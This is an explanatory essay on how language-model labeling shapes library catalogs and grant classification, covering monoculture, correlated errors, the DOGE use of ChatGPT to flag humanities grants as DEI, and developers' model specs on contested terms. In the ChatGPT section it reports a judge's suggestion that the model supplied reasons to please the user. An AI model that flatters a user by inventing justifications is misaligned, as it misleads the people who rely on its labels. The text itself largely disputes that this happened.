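In practice, a language model's answers bunch together even when it draws them at random from its probabilities instead of always picking the most likely one. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) tested the model Olmo 3 on 4,442 families of opinion questions at each stage of its training. The biases that were hardest to remove were mostly present after the first stage, when the model had only learned to predict text. Other biases kept growing through every later stage, as its developers trained it to be a useful assistant.

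Models also resemble a majority more than any one person. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), three people and several models labeled the same texts from the same instructions. The models generally agreed more with the label that at least two of the people had chosen than with the people individually, by an average of 0.08 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Following the majority removes some careless labels, which improves a catalog, but it also removes considered minority readings, and the output looks the same in both cases.

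The closest thing to a measurement of amplification in catalogs is a pilot study of one of MEDLINE's earlier indexing programs. *Automated indexing using NLM's Medical Text Indexer (MTI) compared to human indexing* examined papers from twenty journals and found that the program tended to rank the label "Male" above "Female" and to omit the labels for older people. It also cites research showing that the program predicted less common terms poorly. A program that favors the majority label would produce this pattern, but the study did not compare each label's share before and after automation, so it doesn't establish amplification in Zhao and colleagues' sense.

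### Ten libraries and one model

Suppose 1,000 books deal with racism, and each of ten libraries has a 30% chance of leaving the heading "Racism" off a given book. If the libraries judge separately, the chance that all ten leave it off that book is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. If they all use labels from one model that leaves it off 30% of the books, the same 300 books lack the heading in all ten libraries.

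| | Records without the heading | Books without it in any library |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate judgments | About 3,000 of 10,000 | Almost certainly none |
| One shared model | 3,000 of 10,000 | 300 |

Separate judgments and the shared model would get the same score on a test of average accuracy. But a reader who searches all ten catalogs together will find every book with separate judgments and miss 300 with the shared model.

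Economists and computer scientists call the second arrangement algorithmic monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that it can do harm even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than the judgment it replaces. In their model, two firms take turns, in random order, to hire one person each from the same candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm's more accurate ranking, which is also available to its rival. In some cases, each firm gains by using the algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two together hire worse people than if both had used their own judgment. When both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second chooses from a list whose mistakes have already affected the first choice, whereas a fresh ranking would have given it an independent assessment of the remaining candidates.

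Later papers are less pessimistic about hiring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated an upper limit on the loss in one kind of hiring market and concluded that the risk to overall welfare did not seem grave. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten will go without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm, though sharing one changes which ten.

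That reply doesn't apply to libraries, because headings aren't scarce. One library's decision to assign a heading takes nothing from another, so the number of books that go without can rise. Hedden and Raghavan concede the equivalent point about hiring, that if every firm took anyone who scored above a fixed threshold, a candidate would have a better chance with many algorithms than with one. A catalog is much closer to this case. Kleinberg and Raghavan's proof doesn't apply directly to libraries, since they aren't competing for the best headings, but the value of a second opinion still carries over.

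Libraries could try to get a second opinion by using different models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how similar different models' errors are. On one set of multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected from random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm shortlists the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would miss every shortlist. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% did.

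The random baseline exaggerates the problem, since some applicants really are a poor fit for the job and any sensible ranking would reject them. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that models may likewise agree in the multiple-choice results simply because some questions are easy and others are hard. Once Jo and colleagues allowed for difficulty, most of the excess agreement shrank sharply, and some reversed. They don't consider this conclusive, because they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model shares a weakness, the questions it affects will look hard.

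A theme that appears only through allusion is hard for anyone to spot, so ten catalogers might miss it too. If so, the 30% omissions in the example would not be independent, and the shared model would do less damage than the table suggests. Testing this for headings would require a comparison with human catalogers.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides field evidence from about 4 million job applications that one company, pymetrics, screened for 156 employers. Of the applicants who tried for ten positions, the company's software recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than independent decisions would predict. Every applicant would have passed at least one of the company's models, but some had not applied for a job that used a model they would have passed. A reader who searches a few catalogs is in a similar position.

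Each article in MEDLINE has one record, which searchers everywhere use, so they have no second catalog to try. Amar-Zifkin, Ekmekjian and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic indexing in MEDLINE frequently overlooks important concepts*, checked a sample of records that the library's earlier program had indexed in February and March 2023 and found that the headings represented the article's main concepts in only about half. This is direct evidence that one system can leave out a great deal across a whole catalog, though not about contested choices in particular. Human indexers also worked on a single record per article.

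### One record in many catalogs

When libraries copy a record, a model's label can spread to more catalogs without anyone running the model again. Suppose ten libraries describe a book themselves, six with label A and four with label B. If ninety more libraries copy a record with A, 96 of the 100 catalogs will have A, even though only six of the ten libraries that described the book themselves chose it.

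Libraries were spreading one record's headings across many catalogues by copying long before there were language models, but now the first record may come from a machine. Ex Libris, a library software company, uses generative AI to enrich records in its Community Zone, a pool that its customers share. Frenzel, a metadata analyst at the London School of Economics, reports that staff there examined these records and found that the headings were often too broad. Broad headings are a common reason that a dispute doesn't show in a catalogue, as when *Land tenure* is used for a contested land claim.

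A library that copies such a record can correct it, but Frenzel found that checking a record thoroughly takes at least as long as making one, which removes most of the reason to copy. Frenzel's colleagues also tried using AI to assign economics subject codes, and felt that they became worse at assigning the codes without it. If that is common, the people who are supposed to check machine-made headings will gradually lose the ability to do so. The evidence for this loss of skill is a few people's impressions at one library, and nobody has yet counted how many catalogs have acquired machine-made headings by copying records.

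### Machine-made labels as training data

Suppose a catalog has 10,000 human-made records, 6,000 with label A and 4,000 with label B. A program that always picks the more common label then adds 5,000 records, all labeled A. The share with A rises from 60% to 73%, and a later model trained on the catalog will learn from data in which A is more common than it was in the human-made records.

The added records also make it harder for catalogers to change which label is most common. Suppose opinion shifts and 70% of catalogers choose B from now on. B would catch up after 5,000 new human-made records if there were no machine-made ones, but with them it takes 17,500. A model that picks the more common label would keep assigning the old one until then.

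MEDLINE has the conditions for a feedback loop in which machine suggestions influence the records that later systems learn from. According to the National Library of Medicine's *How is MEDLINE® indexing accomplished?*, its automated indexing system, MTIX, was trained on millions of citations published between 2007 and 2022. An earlier program had been suggesting headings to the library's indexers since 2002, and by 2022 indexing was fully automated. So at least some of the indexers whose work was used to train MTIX had seen a machine's suggestions. How much this affected the headings MTIX assigns is unknown.

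The evidence that training models on machine-made text narrows their output comes from studies of text in general. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) cites several studies in which models trained on other models' output became less varied, and others in which people who used models began to write more alike. *Position* (2026), a paper on how training shapes models, treats the effect on bias as an open question. Machine-made text might compound a bias with each round of training, or it might leave the bias no larger but harder to detect. These problems call for different remedies, since a bias that is hidden but not growing won't show up as a rising share of biased labels.

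Labels can also determine which texts a model learns from. Developers collect far more web pages than they want to use, so they have a program label pages as high or low quality and discard the low ones. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Suchin Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the kind of filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3, which favored pages resembling Wikipedia, books and widely shared web articles. They ran it on articles from American high-school newspapers. The filter was more likely to rate an article as high quality if it came from a larger school, or from a richer, better-educated or more urban area. Students there write more like the texts that the developers had picked as good examples, so the filter favored them without being designed to.

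Newer filters often leave the judgment to a language model. For the FineWeb-Edu collection, released in 2024, a team at the company Hugging Face had Meta's Llama 3 rate several hundred thousand web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They trained a small program on those ratings and kept the pages it scored at least 3, less than a tenth of the original collection. Models trained on the result did better on tests of knowledge and reasoning. But the team had asked Llama 3 to judge usefulness for teaching at grade-school level, and a page can be valuable in other ways.

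The best evidence on whether another model would have drawn the line in the same place comes from scientific articles. In *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, Thelwall (2026) had two freely downloadable models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Google's Gemma 3 27B, score 73,489 articles from 15 health and life-science journals. The instructions came from the UK's national research assessment, which defines quality as rigor, originality and significance. Each model scored every article five times from its title and abstract, and Thelwall averaged the scores. He then used a statistical test to find words that were more common in the higher-scoring half of the articles than in the lower-scoring half.

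Both models tended to give higher scores to research on viruses, genes and cells, and lower scores to studies with questionnaires, patients or students. This might reflect real differences in quality, and Thelwall notes that human experts show some of the same preferences. But the models also differed from each other. Among the articles that GPT-OSS rated more favorably relative to Gemma, 7.6% mentioned "virus", compared with 4.6% of the rest. Gemma gave relatively better scores to machine learning research, and "learning" appeared in 4.2% of the articles it rated more favorably relative to GPT-OSS, compared with 2.0% of the others. At least one model must therefore favor or disfavor some topics for reasons other than quality, but it is impossible to tell which without expert scores for the same articles.

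Despite these leanings, the two models broadly agree, and they ranked the 15 journals in nearly the same order. Thelwall also suggests that larger models may differ less. One possible explanation for the leanings is that Gemma gives more weight to rigor. Scientists disagree about how much rigor should count relative to originality, which is a question of value, and a funder that picks one of these models to sort applications takes a position on it, probably without knowing. The study measured quality scores, not subject headings, but models differ on other labels too. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), each pair of models disagreed about the safety of 10% to 20% of the texts.

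### The case for a single system

American libraries have copied the Library of Congress's cataloging for more than a century and mostly take their headings from its list. A shared model therefore adds little centralization to the wording and placement of headings, and comparing it with ten independent libraries overstates the change. It adds more where catalogers still used their own judgment, as those at Columbia, Harvard and Princeton often did in deciding how specific a heading should be, and it could remove that variety.

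One system can also treat neglected works more fairly than many overworked people can. An article in a backlog has no headings, so a search by heading can't find it, however good the vocabulary is. MEDLINE's program made 850,000 citations findable by heading.

A single system's mistakes are easier to find and fix than the same mistakes made by thousands of separate indexers, each of whom would have to be corrected. Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination should be easier to detect when outcomes depend directly on a single algorithm than when they emerge from many. An example from MEDLINE gives some support to this. Its indexing program used to add the heading *Infant* to articles that contained the phrase "sex assigned at birth", which is common in research on transgender people. Librarians complained, and *Characterizing curation* (2026) reports that the phrase no longer has this effect.

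The argument depends on outsiders being able to see what the system does. *Characterizing curation* also notes that a MEDLINE record's headings can change from one day to the next and that details of the corrections are hard to get. According to the National Library of Medicine, when MTIX replaced an older program in 2024, the F1 score rose from 62% to 87% on labels that say whether a study's subjects were human or animal, and their sex and age group. But the older program's records are still in the database, and a better program doesn't by itself correct them. *Still a filtering failure?* advises people who review medical evidence not to rely on headings alone when they search the years the older program covered.

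## When the person writing the prompt sets the criterion

The program that indexes MEDLINE learned to index from past records. A chatbot will also apply a rule that its user has just made up, and that rule can fit in one short question. In March 2025 a US government employee asked ChatGPT the same question about more than a thousand humanities grants, and the government then canceled nearly all of them. A lawsuit has since made public the question, many of the answers and the employee's explanation of his actions.

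### One question about 1,162 grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that pays for books, documentaries, archives and museum work. It used to award grants only after outside experts, its staff and an advisory council had reviewed the application. On January 20, 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to list grantees that had received federal money "to provide or advance" programs in diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) or environmental justice. DEI originally referred to efforts to recruit and support people from groups that have faced discrimination. Opponents often use the term for a set of political ideas, and many people use it loosely for anything to do with race or gender.

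The American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs' Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026) gives the suing groups' account of what happened next. NEH staff reviewed four years of awards and rated each one high, medium or low for promoting DEI, or "N/A" if they saw no risk of it. Then Justin Fox and Nathan Cavanaugh arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting operation. Fox had never worked in government, administered grants or reviewed humanities projects.

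Fox had already searched public grant descriptions for words he called "Detection Codes", among them "gay", "indigenous", "tribal", "melting pot" and "equality". The list had no matching terms for majorities, such as "white" or "heterosexual". He used the results to draw up lists of the "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". Anyone who sees the search words can tell what Fox was looking for.

The criterion was much harder to see in his second method. For each of the 1,162 grants that the staff had rated "N/A", Fox gave ChatGPT the short description from the agency's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to respond factually in under 120 characters, beginning with "Yes." or "No." and adding a brief explanation. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) found that he did not define DEI for ChatGPT and had no idea how it understood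 the term.

Many of the positive answers concerned projects about a particular people. ChatGPT answered yes for a documentary on the Colfax massacre, in which white men killed scores of Black people in Louisiana in 1873, an anthology of short fiction by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union, a study of the Chinese government's persecution of the Uyghurs, and a history of American women in Paris. Another project used multispectral imaging to read damaged ancient writings attributed to Moses, and ChatGPT explained that the writings offered insight into Jewish thought.

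Other answers are harder to explain. *How the City Became Plastic* is a history of how the plastics industry persuaded American cities to change their building codes. ChatGPT answered yes, but its explanation only restated that the industry had influenced officials and added the hashtag "#DEI". It also answered yes for a University of Minnesota project to digitize anatomical flap books, whose paper layers lift to show the organs beneath, on the grounds that the project was "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts".

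In the best-known case, the High Point Museum in North Carolina wanted to replace its aging heating system to protect its collections (Rogelberg, 2026, *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum's HVAC*). ChatGPT classed the project as DEI because it was "aligning with the goal of providing greater access to diverse audiences". Eleven grants in the spreadsheet were for similar equipment, but ChatGPT flagged only this one and one for the Shelburne Museum in Vermont. Its reason for flagging the Shelburne grant was environmental sustainability, which isn't usually part of DEI. A person applying one definition of DEI throughout would probably not have produced that pattern.

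### How many grants ChatGPT flagged

Fox merged ChatGPT's answers with the NEH staff's ratings in one spreadsheet, which marked 1,057 grants as DEI. That total includes every grant that staff had rated high, medium or low, since Fox counted all three ratings as DEI. Rogelberg, however, treats it as the number that ChatGPT flagged, out of 1,163.

The American Council of Learned Societies puts the number of grants that neither the staff nor ChatGPT had flagged at about 400. If all of these came from the 1,162 that Fox submitted, ChatGPT answered yes for around 760, or about two-thirds. The lists changed over those weeks, so this estimate is rough. The staff had looked at the same grants and found no risk of DEI in any of them.

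The staff's ratings were also judgments about subject matter, not a neutral standard, though the staff knew the field and were trying to comply with an order. They rated one grant "medium" because the book discussed white supremacy and Black women's experience of discrimination. They rated the American Historical Association's grant "high" for environmental justice because it conflicted with the administration's views on climate change. The main difference between the two reviews was that the staff asked whether a grant promoted DEI, while Fox asked whether it related to DEI at all.

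### What the labels changed

Most of the grants would probably have ended regardless of ChatGPT's answers. Fox and Cavanaugh also went through the 400 or so unflagged grants, presumed they were wasteful, and marked them for termination unless they fitted the administration's priorities. In total the government ended more than 1,400 grants and spared about 40.

A yes still mattered because Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, and his deputy Adam Wolfson could recommend grants to save, but Cavanaugh and Fox did not let them save any that related to DEI. If DOGE kept to that rule, an unflagged grant had about a one in ten chance of surviving and a flagged one had none. The label removed the only way to save the grant for the museum's heating system. The museum had already begun the work by then, and its director told Rogelberg that it recovered about 70% of the award.

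McDonald had read some of the explanations and could see they were bad. On April 1 he wrote to Fox that DOGE should let funding continue for projects where it was clear from the "DEI Rationale" column that there was no DEI component. He called the projects that staff had rated "N/A" harmless. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the advice, and Fox sent the termination notices under McDonald's name. Nobody had told McDonald that the explanations came from ChatGPT. When shown examples in his deposition, he said that one mischaracterized the grant and that others gave no reason to end the funding.

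The one-line explanations gave an informed reader enough to spot a mistake, even if the reader didn't know where they came from. But they couldn't help while the people who could act on them had no interest in finding mistakes.

### The ruling and the appeal

On May 7, 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled that the terminations were unlawful. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* lists three grounds. The government had violated the First Amendment by discriminating against grantees for their viewpoints, and the Fifth Amendment by sorting grants by race, sex, religion and similar characteristics without a legitimate reason. Congress had also never given DOGE the authority to end NEH grants. The judge ordered the government to rescind the terminations and barred it from giving the money to anyone else.

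The government argued that McDonald, as head of the agency, had made the decision, but that was hard to reconcile with his email telling Fox that the decision was theirs. It also argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. The government's lawyers described ChatGPT as an "intermediary step" that Fox had used to bring out context in the descriptions and inform the rationale.

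SDNY Blog, which covers the court, quotes Judge McMahon's reply: "There is no distinction to be drawn here between the Government and ChatGPT." She compared the government's excuse to the comedian Flip Wilson's line "The devil made me do it." DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and chosen the criterion, and nobody had meaningfully checked whether the rationales made sense. McMahon called the result an "expressly ideological method of classification."

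The government's argument has some merit, because Fox didn't write the sentence about diverse audiences and probably wouldn't have thought of it. But he asked for a reason to connect each grant to DEI, got one and put it in the spreadsheet. If he had asked temporary workers the same question, the government could hardly have blamed them for answering it.

McMahon also suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to end grants, and supplied them to please him. Language models do tend to go along with what a user seems to want, but ChatGPT apparently answered no several hundred times, including for nine of the eleven heating projects, so it wasn't simply agreeing. The prompt's wording explains most of the yes answers, whether or not the model inferred what Fox wanted.

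The defense of the policy itself is simpler. An elected administration may think the country should not pay for certain kinds of work, and may also want to save the money. ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026) quotes Cavanaugh's testimony that cutting the federal deficit mattered more than the income that grantees lost, though he conceded that DOGE had not reduced it. Part of the judge's answer was that the grants had already been awarded. The law that governs the NEH lets the chairman end an awarded grant if the recipient has substantially failed to do what it was for, but it doesn't allow officials to take back a whole set of awards because they disapprove of the topics.

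The government appealed on July 6, 2026. According to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, the federal appeals court in New York is now considering the equal protection question. In August, McMahon ordered that 2.5% of the grant money be held back in case the plaintiffs' lawyers are awarded fees from it, and postponed any final decision on fees until the appeals are over. The plaintiffs have also appealed, over closed NEH offices and programs, which ACLS's *Federal judge rules to restore National Endowment of the Arts funding* (2026) treats as a separate matter. Neither the ruling nor the appeal depends on whether ChatGPT is good at classifying grants.

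### A prompt is a classification rule

Catalogers use authority records and manuals to decide when a heading applies. Fox had to replace both with a single sentence in his prompt, and the model filled in whatever he left out.

The first gap was the meaning of DEI. In his deposition, Fox said that a grant was DEI if it concerned a specific minority group, by which he meant a particular ethnicity, culture, race, gender or religion. He didn't put this definition in the prompt, so ChatGPT worked from its training text, in which "DEI" appears near words such as "access", "inclusive", "underrepresented" and "community". Museums, universities and libraries use these words routinely, often when describing a digitization project or a new roof.

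NEH applicants had a particular reason to write about diversity. The law that governs the agency directs it to support work that reflects "the diversity and richness of our American cultural heritage", and to give particular regard to scholars and institutions that have traditionally been underrepresented. Applicants who wrote about diverse communities were addressing aims set by Congress, which helped their projects win grants. When Fox ran those descriptions through ChatGPT, the same language made a project more likely to lose its funding.

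The words "at all" were an even bigger problem. Suppose that, in a spreadsheet of 1,000 descriptions, 50 propose a DEI program, another 250 are studies of a minority group, another 400 contain a phrase about reaching wider audiences, and the other 300 contain none of these. A reviewer who asks which grants provide or advance DEI programs, as the president's order did, should get 50. Asking which ones are DEI programs or concern a minority group gives 300. Asking which ones relate at all to DEI could give 700, and every one of those answers would be defensible. The museum's answer was silly but not exactly false, since a better heating system does help preserve things for the public, and the public is diverse.

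Subject catalogers saw long ago that such a low threshold is a problem, because almost every book relates in some way to economics or death. Fox's question had no equivalent to the Library of Congress's 20% rule of thumb, which is crude but keeps catalogers from applying a heading to everything in the catalog.

The word "relate" also blurred the difference between what a work is about and what its author advocates, because it covers both. A documentary about a massacre of Black citizens has race as a subject, but that doesn't make it a diversity program, just as a history of the Communist Party isn't communist because of its subject. Catalogers normally keep subject and advocacy separate because readers with opposite views need to find the same books.

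Fox made matters worse by allowing only yes or no. ChatGPT could not report that a two-sentence description was too short to tell, or add a qualification where a human reviewer would have written "only in the last chapter" or "only if you count the audience". A language model also writes its answer from left to right, so if it has to begin with "Yes" or "No", the explanation comes afterward and has to fit. The answer about plastics reads like an example of this. It says yes and summarizes the project accurately, but gives a hashtag instead of a reason. Models that work through a question before they answer are less prone to this, but they still need a question with a clear meaning.

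Fox and Cavanaugh did not read the applications, the expert reviews or the projects' websites. Cavanaugh defended the spreadsheet's descriptions as thorough. They showed that one book was about plastics and another about Paris, but not what a scholar would argue or how a museum would spend the money. ChatGPT had no more information than Fox did, and it had no way to ask for the application.

ChatGPT rechecked only the grants that the staff had cleared, so it could add grants to the DEI list but never remove one. A grant counted as DEI if either the staff or the model flagged it. Suppose each wrongly flags one unrelated grant in ten, and their mistakes are independent. Then 19% of unrelated grants would be labeled DEI (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), nearly twice as many as either would have mislabeled alone. If both had to agree, 1% would be mislabeled.

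### When a low threshold makes sense

A broad question can still be reasonable. Doctors use screening tests that flag many healthy people, but this works only if someone follows up with a more careful test.

Texas Senate Bill 13, passed in 2025, bars "indecent" and "profane" content from school libraries and gives elected school boards, advised by parents, more say over what the libraries buy. Some districts have used AI to screen their books under the law. Supporters argue that parents should have a say in what their children can borrow at school, and that a librarian's professional judgment about sexual material for a twelve-year-old shouldn't be final. Critics, including many librarians, answer that the definitions are so vague that a cautious district would remove books the law allows.

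The law defines indecent content roughly as a portrayal of sexual or excretory organs or activities that is "patently offensive", wording that closely follows the federal rules for radio and television. A district that wants to screen thousands of books is likely to shorten this definition. If an employee asks a model whether a book contains sexual content, the question leaves out "patently offensive", the hard part of the definition. A health textbook, a memoir of abuse and *Romeo and Juliet* all contain sexual content. Keeping the phrase in the prompt is better, but people in the same town disagree about what is patently offensive, so the district would be using the model to settle a dispute that the law left to local officials.

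A model that sees only a book's title and blurb may draw on what other people have written about the book. If parents in other states have tried to remove a novel, much of that writing is about those attempts. The model could then flag the novel largely because others had objected to it. Past objections are a poor guide to a book's contents, and relying on them makes it easy for one county's complaint to spread to the next.

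The same prompt and model can have very different effects depending on what a district does with the flagged books. Suppose a district has 10,000 books, of which 100 break the law, and a broad prompt flags 95 of those along with 1,900 others. Fewer than one in twenty flagged books breaks the law. If librarians then read the flagged books, they have to check only about a fifth of the collection instead of all of it. If the district removes every flagged book, students lose 1,900 books that the law permits.

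Officials also have a reason to remove too many books rather than too few, because a parent who finds an unlawful book can complain to the board, while a student who would have liked a removed book will probably never hear of it. Asking a broad question and then hurrying the review suits that incentive.

### Rewriting the question

Suppose an official really did have to find NEH grants that provided or advanced DEI programs. A more careful prompt might read:

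> A DEI program means training, recruitment, hiring or admissions designed to increase the representation of a racial, ethnic, religious or other social group. Research about such a group, or about discrimination, does not count by itself. A statement that the work will reach a wide or diverse audience does not count either. Read the attached application and budget. If a passage shows that the grant pays for a DEI program, quote it. Then answer "yes", "no" or "cannot tell".

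The official would also have to decide what happens next. For instance, someone who knows the field could read every "yes" and "cannot tell" answer and a sample of the "no" answers.

Readers can object to every sentence in this version. A supporter of the president's order could complain that it lets through scholarship that argues for DEI without running a program, and a critic could reply that the government shouldn't be making such a list at all. Both objections are useful, and neither was easy to make against Fox's prompt, because nobody could tell what it covered until the answers came back.

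Fox could also have typed in his own definition and asked whether each project focused on a particular ethnicity, culture, race, gender or religion. The last two columns below show the answers that each wording seems to require.

| Project | ChatGPT's answer to Fox | Fox's own definition | The longer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Museum heating system | Yes | No | No |
| *How the City Became Plastic* | Yes | No | No |
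| Colfax massacre documentary | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ancient writings attributed to Moses | Yes | Yes | No |
| Linking humanities courses to careers, including for underserved students | Yes | Probably no | Cannot tell without the application |

Putting Fox's definition in the prompt would have spared the grants for the heating system and the book on plastics, and made the rest of the list more consistent. It would also have made the legal problem plain to anyone who read the prompt, because the definition sorts grants by the race, sex or religion of the people they concern. A clear criterion can be just as unfair as a vague one, but it is easier to challenge, and an official who has to write it out may reconsider it.

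Reversing the question is a quick way to test how much a prompt's wording affects the answer. Someone could give ChatGPT the same 1,162 descriptions and ask whether each one relates at all to the diversity and richness of the American cultural heritage, which Congress told the NEH to support. The documentary, the digitized Black newspapers and the museum's heating system would probably all get a yes again, this time as a reason to continue their funding. This would show that a yes from such a prompt carries very little information, because a user who wants the opposite result can get a yes for that too. It wouldn't prove that the grants deserved funding, since the reversed question is as loaded as Fox's and has the same low threshold. The two questions also ask about different things, so a yes to both is no contradiction.

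## What model developers tell models to do with contested terms

A publisher might ask a chatbot for five tags for a new book about farmworkers who crossed into the United States without permission. The request includes no approved vocabulary and, unlike the question about the humanities grants, doesn't lean either way. The model still has to choose a term for these people. Its choice is a default, the label a system gives when nobody has told it which side of a dispute to take. The default comes partly from the text the model learned from and partly from its developer, who trained it to give some kinds of answers over others.

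Two large developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, publish long documents describing how they want their models to behave. They wrote these documents mainly for conversations and computer tasks, not cataloging, so it isn't obvious how the guidance applies to the farmworker book.

### Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Claude should prefer neutral terms to politically loaded ones where it can, give balanced information on political questions, and present several perspectives where there is no consensus on the facts or the morals. It should generally not offer unsolicited political opinions. The newsletter post *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution* quotes the aim that people "across the political spectrum" should rightly see Claude as fair. Businesses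 that build products on Claude can change these defaults, within limits.

Anthropic also wants Claude to offer information that a user would probably want but hasn't requested, and to say when a plan seems mistaken while leaving the decision to the user. If a cataloger asks for a heading that the Library of Congress has replaced, Claude should therefore mention the replacement. Anthropic uses the constitution at several stages of training, and has Claude use it to write training examples.

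On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values: its models should be faithful to what people intend, limit harm, tell the truth about what they know and do, help people decide for themselves, and act with care. OpenAI made the change because models increasingly need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

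OpenAI dropped most of its guidance on style but kept objectivity as a strong default. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a user or developer can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer one from what it thinks the person wants to hear. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) quotes new text that lets the model raise consequences a user may have overlooked. The model must not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as the user's actual decision.

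Mowshowitz found the new edition similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the new edition.

Both documents suggest roughly the same neutral tag for the farmworker book, unless the publisher asks for one that takes a side. Neither document includes a list of contested terms.

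### From a paragraph to a tag

The 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, since replaced by a newer one, required models to avoid subjective terms on controversial topics unless they were quoting or citing a source. It also required them to describe the significant views and give each one attention in proportion to its acceptance and evidence. A paragraph about immigrants without legal status can report that US law calls them aliens, that many of them call themselves undocumented, and that some people object to each word, but a tag can't divide its space between the two names.

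That edition also had examples of very short answers. If a user asks whether it would be okay to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war, and allows only "Yes" or "No", the model should answer "Yes", since hardly anyone would defend the other answer. For a user who insists that the model pick a side in a debate, OpenAI's sample reply is a joke about flipping an imaginary coin. That is a graceful way to decline in conversation. But if a program flipped a coin between "illegal immigrants" and "undocumented immigrants" for each of 1,000 books, a reader who searched for either phrase would miss about 500 of them.

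The model could also avoid the problem by tagging the book "Agriculture" and "California" and leaving the people out. OpenAI warned against the same kind of avoidance in conversation in 2025, arguing that refusing to discuss a polarizing topic is "itself a form of agenda" and favors the status quo. For a tag, the practical objection is stronger because people looking for books on these farmworkers won't find this one.

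OpenAI ranks instructions in a "chain of command", with its own rules first, then those of the developer who built the application, then the user's. In a library, the developer is usually a software company and the user is a cataloger. The ranking doesn't include the readers who will search the catalog or the people the book describes. OpenAI noted in 2025 that a developer can override the objective default without the user knowing. A software company could therefore tell a model which term to prefer, and catalogers who accept the model's suggestions might not know.

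If the company tells the model to use only LCSH, the default for wording mostly stops mattering, and the model should suggest *Noncitizens* and *Illegal immigration* even if "unauthorized" seems more neutral. In March 2026 OpenAI said it wants models to follow the chain of command "even when some people might disagree with the result". Under the 2025 edition, text that a program retrieves has no authority of its own, so old catalog records that list ten similar books under a since-replaced heading would be evidence of past practice, not an instruction to repeat it. Testing would be needed to show whether a model actually treats them that way.

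The new Spec's section on context is harder to apply. It tells the model to use past conversations and memories to understand what people want, but not to guess at a political perspective. If a cataloger has changed "illegal immigrants" to "undocumented immigrants" on five earlier books, the change could reflect the library's house style, which the model ought to remember, or the cataloger's own politics, which it ought not to assume. A sensible model would ask before labeling the sixth book, but a program that labels books overnight has nobody to ask.

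If the same program accepts only a comma-separated list of labels, a model can't mention that a term is disputed without breaking the format. Both developers want their models to raise such disputes, but the person who designs the output decides whether anyone can read them.

### Tests of political even-handedness

In November 2025 Anthropic released a test made up of 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 political topics. The prompts in each pair ask for the same kind of help from opposite sides, for example an essay in favor of a policy and an essay against it. A Claude model graded whether the two answers were equally thorough, engaged and well argued.

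Fortune (2025) reports that 97% of answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were graded even-handed, compared with 96% for xAI's Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic chose the topics and used its own model as the grader, which is a reason for caution, but a test rigged in its favor would probably not have ranked two competitors first. All these models are now more than a year old.

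The test also measured how often a model acknowledged opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged them in 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 28%, although their even-handedness scores were only a point apart. So a model can treat both sides alike without often mentioning opposing views.

OpenAI had published its own test a month earlier, with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. OpenAI graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, giving the model's own political opinion, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. By this measure, the GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 ChatGPT answers in ordinary use showed any sign of political bias.

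Most of the faults that these tests measure can't occur in a tag. One two-word tag can't be more thorough than another, and neither can inflame or dismiss a user who only asked for labels. Comparing tags in pairs doesn't help either, because models that handle a contested term in different ways could all get a perfect score for symmetry. If one book about the farmworkers argues for deportation and another argues for legal status, a model that tags both "Illegal aliens" treats the authors identically, and so does one that tags both "Undocumented immigrants". A third model might copy each author's preferred phrase, which also looks fair to both but puts books on the same people under different names.

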